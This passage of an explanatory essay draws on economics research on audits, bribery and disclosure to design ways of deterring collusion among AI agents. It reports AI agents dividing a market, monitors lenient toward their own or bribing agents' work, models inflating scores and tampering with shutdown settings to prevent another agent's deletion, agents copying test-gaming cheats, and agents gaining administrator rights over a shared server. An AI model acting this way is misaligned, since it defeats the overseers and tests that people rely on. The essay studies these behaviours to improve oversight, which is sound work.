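*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of penalties on AI agents that can collude. Two agents each run a firm that makes the same two products. In every round they decide how much of each to produce, and the price falls as the firms' total output rises. The agents can't send each other messages, but they see the history of the market. They can still collude if each gradually leaves one product to the other, giving each a near-monopoly.

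The researchers compared the outcome with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, which economists expect when two firms each maximise their own profit independently. They counted collusion as severe if, for example, one firm's dominance of a product pushed market concentration more than 80% above this benchmark. They ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules, with various pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash running the firms.

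Collusion became severe in 50% of runs with no rule against it and in 44.4% of runs with a written ban, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ban clearly described the forbidden behaviour, including specialising in one product and leaving the other to a competitor, and warned that the firms' decisions "may be monitored". Under the ban, pairs running on Grok-4 Fast colluded less, while pairs running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more.

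Under the third set of rules, a simple program checked the market data every round. It first warned a firm. If the pattern continued, it took 35% of the firm's profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it, and could eventually suspend the firm from the market. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, and every pairing of models improved.

The researchers based these penalties on the same kind of deterrence condition as the one for the roads department, with the extra profit from colluding as the gain. Suppose a firm earns $1,600 a round by dividing the market and would earn $1,300 by competing. A 35% fine costs it $560, so the fine outweighs the extra $300 if the program imposes it at least 54% of the time. A program that checks every round can easily impose it that often if signs of collusion are visible in the market data.

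A fine also reduced the profit that the agents were instructed to maximise. The ExploitGym agents, by comparison, had no score to lose on an impossible task.

But the experiment is better evidence for enforcement than for announcements. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It would rarely have needed to act if the threat alone had been enough. Many agents seem to have changed their behavior only after a warning or a fine. Correcting agents this way is useful in a market with many rounds, but it would not help a principal whose agents can do serious damage the first time.

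The agents also received more information under the enforced rules than under the ban. Each round, a firm received a notice saying whether it was under review and advising it to diversify across products. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this frequent, specific advice. Testing this would require a version with the same notices and no fines.

The agents may also have learned to avoid only the signs of collusion that the program looked for, which were concentration and specialisation. The researchers used the same two features to measure collusion, so an agent could appear to have stopped colluding by making a little more of the second product while still keeping prices high. The firms' total profits fell by only about 16%, and fines may account for some of that drop. Olken avoided this problem by measuring the roads separately from the audits. A comparable check here would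 be to measure the prices customers paid.

### Does the threat work through its cost or as a reminder?

A sentence about audits may influence a model in two ways. The model may weigh the expected penalty against the gain, as assumed in the deterrence condition, or the sentence may remind it that the behaviour is forbidden and that somebody cares, in which case the probability and the penalty hardly matter. The Brazilian experiment has the same ambiguity, because the mayors with the higher audit risk were also the only ones to get a letter from the agency. Zamboni and Litschig think the letter itself mattered little, but their design cannot separate its effect from that of the higher audit risk.

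If announcing audits deters collusion only by reminding agents of the rule, a principal can restate the rule in every task instead of paying for audits. But if it works because agents expect a penalty, the announcement will fail once they discover that audits are rare, easily fooled or without consequences.

The evidence is mixed on whether warnings deter agents through the expected penalty or by reminding them of the rule. The blackmail experiment somewhat supports the first explanation, because a plain reminder should work about as well at 5% as at 95%. But a higher number may also make the warning sound more serious or make the model suspect a test. In the market experiment, the ban was a reminder with a vague threat, and it had little effect. This suggests that reminders are weak when breaking the rule is profitable every round, but it does not show that the agents weighed the expected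 penalty when the fines began.

A better test would vary the probability of an audit and the penalty separately. Suppose the software company's two reviewers each gain 10 points by approving a change without running the tests, and an audit always detects this. Researchers could give different pairs of agents the following instructions, with the rule worded the same way each time.

| What the agents are told | Expected penalty | Prediction if cost deters | Prediction if a reminder deters |
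|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, with no mention of audits | None stated | Collude | Comply |
| 50% chance of an audit, penalty of 10 points | 5 points | Collude | Comply |
| 50% chance of an audit, penalty of 40 points | 20 points | Comply | Comply |
| 10% chance of an audit, penalty of 200 points | 20 points | Comply | Comply |

The most informative comparison is between the two conditions with a 50% audit probability, one with a penalty of 10 points and the other with a penalty of 40. Agents that respond only to a reminder, or to an alarming percentage, should behave the same in both. Agents that weigh the expected penalty against the gain should collude under the smaller penalty and stop under the larger one. Raising the gain from 10 points to 30 should then make them collude again. Real agents will probably not switch this neatly, but the direction of the changes would still suggest whether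 they respond to the penalty and the gain. The penalty must be something the agent has reason to avoid, such as a deduction from the score it is instructed to maximise.

Researchers could also measure a violation that the audit does not cover. Suppose the company announces audits of skipped tests but not of false entries in the work log. If the announcement reminds the agents to be honest, both violations should become rarer. If the agents are calculating their chances of being caught, skipped tests should fall while false entries stay the same or increase. The extra jobs for relatives in Java look more like calculation, since a general reminder to be honest should have discouraged favouritism too.

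## What keeps the auditor from joining the collusion?

An audit deters only if the auditor reports what it finds. Suppose the roads department sends an auditor to drill into the new street. The auditor finds thin asphalt and tells the contractor before writing the report, which would cost the contractor $150,000. The contractor will pay up to that amount for the auditor's silence, and an auditor on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting unless somebody checks the auditor too.

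Raising the penalty doesn't solve this. Doubling it to $300,000 also doubles what the auditor's silence is worth to the contractor. Becker's cheap policy of rare audits and enormous penalties therefore works badly when the contractor can bribe the auditor.

### A monitor with something to sell

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Jean Tirole analysed the problem with three parties: a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sees more of that work than the principal can. In one of his examples, a factory worker makes parts, and a production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

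If the engineer and the worker can't make private deals, the owner can simply pay the engineer the same wage whatever the report says, so the engineer has no reason to lie. The owner can then cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports many faults, and is as well informed as if the owner had inspected the parts in person.

Private deals between the engineer and the worker ruin this arrangement. Each fault the engineer doesn't report saves the worker money, and the two can share the saving. Tirole shows that the engineer is then useless in this example, because the owner cannot get the information at any price. The result is this extreme because the owner observes only delivery. If customers later return faulty parts, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to the returns.

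The roads department could also try to outbid the contractor by paying its auditor $150,000 for reporting thin asphalt. This is expensive, and an auditor who can invent evidence could extort money from honest contractors by threatening to report them for the reward.

Tirole expects most hidden payments to take the form of favours, not cash. Long relationships make favours easier to exchange. He suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. He also cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French public enterprises usually sided with their workers and kept information from management.

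The contractor can also pay the auditor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying a supervisor to misreport its findings. If the auditor never drilled into the street, a later search of its files won't find any hidden evidence. The software company's two reviewers are closer to this case because they skip the tests.

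### Auditors who work for the polluter

In many industries, the firm under audit chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. An auditor is supposed to visit each plant three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases.

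The regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their licences, but it thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the researchers' estimate of what the measurements cost. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed about half of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the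 engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of the comparison plants. The auditors there did not expect the visits, and the results did not affect their pay. These auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of plants, but the engineers found them above it at 59%. The auditors reported levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while the engineers found levels in that range at 19%. Reporting narrow compliance presumably attracts less attention than reporting very low pollution.

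Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings at comparison plants falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but some remained. Auditors in the new system reported airborne particle levels just under the limit at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were less likely to report that a plant complied when they worked under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

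Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found their average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases at over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have deterred pollution where an honest report was likely to lead to severe punishment.

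The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting because it depends partly on a few comparison plants with extremely high readings. Capping the highest readings shrank the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, but the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' records of past violations.

### Which parts of the reform can take the credit?

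The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, payment from a central fund, the higher fee and the re-checks, because every plant in the new system received all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone, and they argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could offset the effect of higher pay with a side payment. Re-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep attracting clients. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

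The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new system, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but something else that changed between the two years may explain the jump.

The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. During the late round of visits, auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at comparison plants, perhaps because they realised the engineers might check those too. Extra income did not by itself make auditors honest, since firms working under both systems had it whichever plant they were visiting. The higher fee may still have helped by giving auditors something to lose.

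In 2015 Gujarat's regulator introduced software that assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. J-PAL, the researchers' own network, describes the change in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But somebody still has to run the software, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the auditors' readings could eventually collude with them.

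### Rigging the lottery

Customs officials in Madagascar got around the random assignment of inspectors. At the main port, Toamasina, brokers submit import declarations for their clients, and a computer system is supposed to assign each declaration to an inspector at random. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) looked for inspectors who handled a particular broker's declarations far more often than random assignment would produce, and concluded that about 10% of declarations had been assigned in breach of the official rules.

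These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the declarations would have yielded 26% more tax without the manipulation. They observed no bribes, but they think brokers paid computer staff or the port's manager to send declarations to a friendly inspector, who then shared in the tax saving.

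The inspectors already had strong financial reasons to be honest. They earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's average income, and kept 5 to 20% of any fines they imposed. This resembles the plan to outbid the contractor, but the reward seems to have been too small. Only 6% of inspectors surveyed thought that unethical conduct led to punishment.

The most corrupt inspectors looked like some of the best because they collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues. They did so despite leaving much of the tax owed uncollected, because they had arranged to receive the most valuable shipments. A software company could likewise mistake colluding AI reviewers for good ones if it judged them by the value of the work they handled.

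In November 2017 the customs service gave the job of assigning inspectors to an outside company, GasyNet. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they returned about four months later. Staff in the customs computer department had found a way to keep some declarations, about 7% of the total over the period, from reaching GasyNet. Suspicious pairings remained rare among the declarations that GasyNet did assign.

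The reform was not a randomized experiment, so its effect on tax revenue is uncertain. But the contrast between declarations that went through GasyNet and those that bypassed it is strong evidence that manipulation caused the pairings. The researchers identified the bypass by comparing the declarations that cleared customs each day with those GasyNet had assigned. A company that picks reviewers at random for its AI agents could similarly compare finished work with assigned reviews.

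### Excusing the violation

In Udaipur district, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, nurses' attendance was measured accurately, but officials changed what counted as a violation. Government nurses there were often absent from village health centres. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, by Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, reports a randomized experiment in which a local charity, Seva Mandir, monitored some of these nurses. They had to stamp a register three times a day with a locked, password-protected machine. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay, and one who did so for a second month would face suspension.

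Seva Mandir monitored 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres every Monday and used 39 others as a comparison group. On unannounced Monday visits between May and October 2006, staff found the nurse present 59% of the time at monitored centres and 30% at comparison centres, although visits to the comparison centres began only in September. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups.

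The stamped registers suggest what went wrong. At larger centres, where Seva Mandir monitored a second nurse, attendance fell but recorded absences did not rise. Instead, nurses claimed more "exempt days" for meetings, surveys and other official duties. Seva Mandir could record these claims but not verify them. That was the job of the nurses' supervisors in the health administration, who were also responsible for deducting pay.

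There is no evidence that the nurses paid anyone for this. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the local health administration deliberately undermined the scheme and gave attendance a low priority. The charity was independent, but it could not impose penalties itself. The software company would have the equivalent problem if it automatically recorded every skipped test, but a manager or supervising agent accepted "test unavailable" as an excuse without checking.

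### Making the price of silence uncertain

Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner, in *Making Corruption Harder* (2019), propose varying monitors' pay and keeping the amounts secret. An agent who doesn't know how much a monitor stands to lose can't tell how large a bribe to offer, and if the offer is too small, the monitor files a report.

Suppose the contractor gains $20,000 from thin asphalt if the auditor stays silent and loses $20,000 if the auditor reports it. The department pays honest auditors a bonus, and an auditor who takes a bribe has a 50% chance of losing it. An auditor with a $40,000 bonus therefore expects to lose $20,000 by taking a bribe and will refuse any bribe below that amount. If the department spends $40,000 per auditor to give every auditor this bonus, the bribe would leave the contractor no profit from cheating.

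Now suppose a private lottery gives half the auditors a $40,000 bonus and the other half nothing. An auditor without a bonus accepts any bribe, but the contractor does not know which auditors received a bonus. For simplicity, assume that an auditor accepts when the bribe equals its expected loss and that the contractor pays no extra penalty if the bribe is discovered.

| Bribe offered | Contractor's average result if every auditor has the bonus | Contractor's average result if half have it |
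|---|---|---|
| $1 | −$20,000 | About $0 |
| $10,000 | −$20,000 | −$5,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the contractor offers $10,000, for example, it gains $10,000 with half the auditors and loses $20,000 with the other half, an average loss of $5,000. No offer makes cheating profitable on average, and the department now spends an average of only $20,000 per auditor. It could reduce this to about $12,300 by using a finer range of secret bonuses.

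The saving depends on the contractor not learning what the auditor earns. An auditor without a bonus has good reason to tell the contractor, and a contractor who meets the same auditor repeatedly may find out without being told. Chassang and Ortner also show that the benefit depends on what the parties already know about each other. Private variation in pay would therefore work best alongside random assignment, which limits how long the same auditor and contractor deal with each other.

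### Monitors that are lenient without a bribe

AI monitors may be lenient toward an agent even when they get nothing in return. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, asked ten leading models to judge actions such as code changes. The models rated an action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own previous turn in a conversation than when a user presented it. This made them up to five times more likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes lowered its risk rating for emailing a confidential document from 9 or 10 out of 10 to zero.

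Telling a model that it had written something barely changed its ratings. The models also weren't lenient towards another model's work placed in the same position. The researchers think the models recognise their own output, but a model may instead be continuing the reasoning that led to the action. Either way, it is sensible to have a fresh copy of the model review the work without seeing the conversation that produced it. The models were stricter when they reviewed work this way, though this does not show that they were impartial.

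*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, 2026) found that seven models took steps to prevent the deletion of another AI agent, including inflating its evaluation scores and tampering with shutdown settings. The highest rate was 99%, for Gemini 3 Flash, and the behaviour persisted even when the other agent was hostile. The scenarios were staged and deletion is an unusually severe consequence, but the results suggest that a harsh penalty could make an AI monitor less willing to report a violation, even when the agent offers it nothing. Such a monitor would be more like Crozier's foremen than a bribed auditor.

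### When the monitor and the agent are the same model

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because auditors could no longer attract clients by being lenient. If the software company runs all its reviewers on one model, choosing among them at random still makes it harder for two particular agents to arrange a deal in advance. But every copy has the same weights, so they are probably all similarly lenient. The company would need to draw reviewers from several models, and even these may share weaknesses if their developers trained them on similar data. It should also prevent the agents from tampering with the random selection, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the server they all used.

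A reviewer should not benefit from approving the work. If the company scores both agents on how quickly the pair finishes, the reviewer has a conflict of interest, like an auditor paid by the polluter. The company could instead score the reviewer on whether its verdicts turn out to be right. But Luo and colleagues calculated that when the partner's work is usually correct, a reviewer can score well by approving it unread. The company should therefore also check that the reviewer ran the tests. It must give the reviewer enough time and computing budget to run them, just as Gujarat's auditors needed a fee that covered their measurements.

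Secretly varying a reviewer's reward is harder to apply to AI agents. It works only if the reviewer responds to the reward and its partner can't find out what the reward is. Two copies of the same model might simply share that information.

A re-check is useful only if the re-checker makes different mistakes from the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer misses one faulty change in five. If an independent re-checker also misses one in five, only one fault in 25 gets past both. A copy of the reviewer that misses the same faults would still let through one in five. The Gujarat engineers took new measurements at the plant instead of judging whether the auditor's report seemed plausible. The software company could likewise have an ordinary program rerun the tests on a random sample of approved changes, and ask people or a different model to examine what the tests don't cover. If it rewarded the reviewer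 for agreeing with another copy of itself, it would also reward both copies for making the same mistake.

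## Does disclosure deter collusion or help it?

Suppose the roads department starts recording the price and thickness of every new street. It could give this record to its auditor, publish it for residents, or let contractors look up one another's entries. The auditor could use it to find thin asphalt, and residents could complain about their own street. But contractors who had secretly agreed to keep their prices high could use it to check that nobody was undercutting the rest.

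### Telling an overseer who can withhold money

The village teams in Olken's road experiment received their money in instalments. Before each instalment, the team had to explain to an open village meeting how it had spent the last one, and the meeting had to approve the account. This gave the meeting real power, but usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most belonged to the village elite. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without a written invitation, and the village head decides who gets one.

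In a second randomized experiment in the same villages, Olken tried to increase participation in these meetings. In 199 villages, his team handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In another 202, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers returned the forms to a sealed box, and a fieldworker read out a summary at the meeting. The other 207 villages invited people as usual.

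The invitations raised attendance by about 40%. Villagers also brought up corruption at about 50% more meetings, though this was still rare. Missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Invitations did reduce missing spending on labour, by 14 to 22 points, but not missing spending on materials. A villager who had worked unpaid while the team billed for the work could hope to recover the wages by speaking up. Nobody had as much to gain personally from exposing missing gravel. Olken thinks this difference in motive explains the result better than a difference in knowledge, because villagers' suspicions matched the inflated prices of materials but not the missing wages. The result is discouraging for the use of open meetings against collusion, since stealing materials, unlike stealing wages, usually takes a supplier's help.

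The comment forms worked only when the village elite did not control them. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points where schoolchildren took the forms home, although these estimates are imprecise. It did not fall where neighbourhood heads distributed them, yet the comments were more favourable, probably because the heads had given the forms to people who liked the project. A company that asks its AI agents about one another's work could make the same mistake by letting a supervising agent choose which agents to ask.

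Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed Olken's data in a 2020 working paper and found that the invitations and forms reduced missing spending by 8 to 10 percentage points in villages that did not expect an audit, about as much as an audit did. The invitations and forms had almost no effect in villages that expected an audit, where people were also less likely to attend meetings or speak at them. Villagers may have felt that their own efforts mattered less once auditors were coming. However, this comparison divides the villages into small groups, and the researchers made it long after the original results were known.

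### Telling the public

Poor families in New Delhi are entitled to a ration card for cheap food, but often need to bribe someone to get it. *Is transparency an effective anti‐corruption strategy?* (Peisakhin and Pinto, 2010) reports a field experiment on whether an information request could replace the bribe. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, Peisakhin and Pinto divided about 100 slum dwellers into four groups. One group applied through a middleman, with a $20 bribe for each applicant. Another used India's freedom-of-information law to ask about the status of their applications and the normal processing time. A third attached a letter of support from a local charity, and the last applied in the ordinary way.

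*Using RTI Rivals Bribery in Fighting Bureaucracy* (2011) reports that 94% of applicants who paid a bribe and 94% of those who requested information had their cards within a year, compared with 21% of the others. The median wait was 82 days with a bribe, 120 days with an information request and 343 days with an ordinary application. In a follow-up experiment described in *Transparency and Corruption*, Peisakhin (2012) compared slum dwellers with middle-class applicants and found that officials treated the two groups almost equally when the poor used the right-to-information law.

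The researchers could not say why the requests worked. A clerk who has to explain a delay in writing may worry that a superior will read the explanation. The applicants also knew exactly what they were owed and had a strong reason to pursue it, like the unpaid workers in Java. But the experiment does not show that clerks took fewer bribes overall. They may have put these applicants first and kept charging everyone else.

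Publishing information can also expose honest people to punishment. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) describes a randomized experiment in Vietnam, where a single party controls who can run for the National Assembly. Delegates can question ministers in public. The Assembly already published transcripts, but in files of 200 pages or more. Working with the online newspaper VietnamNet, the researchers gave 144 randomly chosen delegates their own web pages, which showed everything they said and a daily scorecard of how often they spoke and criticised the government.

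On average, the pages did not change how many questions delegates asked or how critical those questions were. But delegates from provinces with widespread internet access became more cautious. In the two biggest cities, the pages led delegates to ask roughly one fewer question and reduced the critical share of their questions by about 12 percentage points. Delegates with pages were also 10% less likely to win re-election the following year, mainly because party leaders did not renominate them or moved them to harder districts. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had responded.

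The finding about internet access is weaker than the rest because the lottery did not decide which provinces had it. Anderson objects in *Sunshine works* that the two groups of delegates already differed before the experiment. He adds that for more than 80% of delegates, the same results predict a slightly positive effect that chance could explain. The study also measured criticism, not corruption. Still, the lower re-election rate suggests that publicity mostly helps whoever has the power to punish. If the roads department published each inspector's reports by name, contractors with friends in city hall could find out which inspectors were strict and have them moved.

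### Telling the other agents

Colluding agents have their own problem, because each can gain by cheating the others. Suppose two concrete suppliers each earn $100,000 a quarter while both keep prices high. A supplier that secretly offers discounts earns $150,000 a quarter until its rival finds out. A price war then cuts its earnings to $60,000 a quarter for three quarters, which costs it $120,000. If the discounts stay secret for one quarter, the supplier gains $50,000 and loses more than twice that in the price war. If they stay secret for three quarters, it gains $150,000, which is more than it loses. Anything that exposes discounts sooner therefore helps sustain the collusion.

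Denmark's competition authority seems to have accidentally helped concrete firms coordinate their prices. The firms posted list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts. The authority believed buyers would bargain harder if they knew what others paid, so in October 1993 it decided to publish the actual prices that 18 plants charged for two grades of concrete. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. The authority stopped publishing in 1996.

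This was not a randomized experiment, and construction was recovering from a recession at the time. But concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the industry had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. The average price of all concrete rose much less than the price of the two published grades.

The regional pattern also suggests that publication caused the price increases. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local competitors, and the firms' prices there moved closer together. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where many plants had no close competitor to watch. Albaek and colleagues found no evidence of an explicit agreement, but the firms may not have needed one once each could see what the others charged.

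Workers on a British fruit farm also held back only where they could see one another. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied pickers whose pay depended on how much they picked compared with the average in the field. A fast picker raised the average, which reduced everyone else's pay. If they all slowed down equally, they earned the same money for less work. When the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilogram, productivity rose by at least 50%. Under the old scheme, pickers had held back on a crop where they could see one another, but not on one whose tall plants hid them. Pickers who slowed down simply out of kindness would have done so among the tall plants too, although the farm did not assign the pay schemes or crops at random.

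### Publishing bribes to a group of AI agents

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested disclosure among AI agents in 4,320 games. Five agents played 15 rounds, and each received 10 points per round to keep or put into a common pool. Every point in the pool returned ρ points to each agent, where ρ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. With ρ at 0.5, a contributed point earned the group 2.5 points but returned only 0.5 to its contributor. Each agent therefore did best by keeping its points while the others contributed.

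One agent, the leader, could fine the others. In most of the games, agents could also send the leader points with a private note. The leader could keep the points and still impose a fine.

Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna were still lenient toward agents that offered them payment. When the researchers told leaders only to maximise their own earnings, the average fine for contributing nothing was 7.7 points for agents that offered no payment and 1.8 for agents that did. At a ρ of 0.5, an agent that keeps all 10 points comes out 5 points ahead before any fine. A fine of 7.7 makes keeping them unprofitable, but a fine of 1.8 leaves it profitable even after a one-point payment to the leader. Telling leaders to put the group's earnings first made fines smaller overall, but agents that paid still got lower ones.

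In half the games, all players could see a history of who had contributed, who had offered the leader points, whether the leader had accepted, and whom it had fined. In some games the researchers also replaced one player with a program that never contributed and always offered the leader one point. The table gives the change in the group's total earnings when the players could see the history. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

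| Model | What the leader was told to maximise | All players choose freely | One player always pays and never contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Its own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Its own and the group's earnings | −1.5%* | −12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The group's earnings first | −2.0%* | −3.5%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Its own earnings | +3.7%* | −4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Its own and the group's earnings | +0.8%* | −6.1% |
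| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The group's earnings first | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Disclosure had mixed effects when all players chose freely, but it reduced earnings in all six conditions with a paying free rider. The drop was statistically significant in five of them.

The two models reached this result in different ways. Agents in the GPT-5.6 Luna groups seem to have learned from the disclosed history that bribery worked. Even without the scripted free rider, they offered the leader three to four times as much when everyone could see the payments. Under leaders told to maximise their own earnings, agents that had paid and escaped a fine kept paying and contributing nothing 94% of the time with disclosure and 75% without it. The pattern reversed under leaders told to put the group first, where the rate was 63% with disclosure and 83% without it.

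Claude Haiku 5.5 agents almost never offered payments, and their leaders did not reward the few that did. Their groups lost because the other players tended to contribute less after seeing someone contribute nothing, even when the leader fined the free rider. The fines also destroyed points the group could have kept. Under leaders who put the group first, the same history raised earnings when everyone chose freely, perhaps because players could see that others were contributing.

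The players who saw the history could do little about it because they could not replace the leader, appeal against a fine or report a bribe to anyone above the leader. The village meetings in Java, by contrast, could refuse to release the next instalment. The experiment therefore shows that publishing bribes among the agents involved is a poor remedy, but it does not show what would happen if an overseer read the same history and punished the leader. The players also saw contributions, payments and fines together, so Baltaji and Varshney cannot tell which of these caused the damage.

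### One cheat in a shared record

Companies often give AI agents a shared record so that they can build on one another's work. Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) ran 17 preregistered experiments (with design and analysis fixed in advance) on 20,111 agents to test how cheating spreads through such records. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

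When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked that code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The four other OpenAI models that Vaid tested also cheated far more often after seeing an accepted cheat. A single accepted cheat among the earlier submissions raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%.

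The agents learned from one another how to break the principal's rule, and then broke it together. This is collusion under the working definition that Rose and colleagues use, which counts observing another agent's actions as communication. It differs greatly from bribing an inspector, though, because the agents did not bargain or conceal anything.

Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. In Brazil, mayors became more honest after news of an audit in a neighbouring municipality, but that news did not include instructions for committing the fraud, whereas a record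 that contains the cheat's code also shows other agents how to cheat.

Vaid suggests that the agents took acceptance as permission and that the record also showed them how to cheat. The evidence supports both. Agents copied identical code much more often when the record marked it as accepted. But 74 of 84 still copied it when Vaid removed the labels and left only a sentence explaining how acceptance worked. That sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat even when they worked alone and had no example to copy.

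Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, one message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 agents to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Placement also mattered, since a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

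Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not mark any work as accepted. Over three rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% where honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, but cheating was more persistent within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

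Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one accepted. Model choice may therefore matter more than the record's design, but this result covers only one model on one kind of task. Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### What to show to whom

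The evidence favours sending detailed records to someone who can act on them and has a reason to. The software company would therefore give the full log of tests, approvals and rejected work to a monitor that can block a change. A customer who reports a bug could also have the right to ask who approved the change and whether the reviewer ran the tests, much as the applicants in New Delhi asked about their own files.

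The two reviewers have to read the code they are reviewing, but they do not need a list of which other reviewers skipped the tests and got away with it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. The company could also remove rejected cheats from the shared record, though Vaid has not tested whether this stops the copying. Honest agents would then not see those cheats either, so they could not warn their teammates about them.

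Nobody has run the most direct comparison, in which the same record goes only to an overseer in some groups, only to the agents in others, and to both in the rest. We can learn little from the AI experiments about agents that try to hide their collusion, because Vaid's agents cheated openly and the GPT-5.6 Luna agents kept offering bribes when all the players could see the offers. If an overseer with the power to punish had been reading the record, the agents might have stopped, or they might have moved the bribes somewhere the record did not cover.

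## Do limits on communication, contact and memory prevent collusion?

A principal can also try to keep its agents apart. The roads department could have contractors submit their paperwork through a website so that they never meet an inspector, or move each inspector to a new district every few months. The software company could close the chat between its two reviewers, give them new partners or erase their memory after each task.

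There is little randomized evidence from real workplaces, and the closest experiments changed who deals with whom. One in Tajikistan stopped firms from handing their tax returns to officials in person, and one in Pakistan moved tax inspectors between posts. Neither restricted what officials could say to one another, which would be the nearest equivalent to closing a chat between AI agents. The most useful evidence on limiting what colluding parties can say comes from auctions and from simulations with AI agents.

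### Filing taxes without meeting an official

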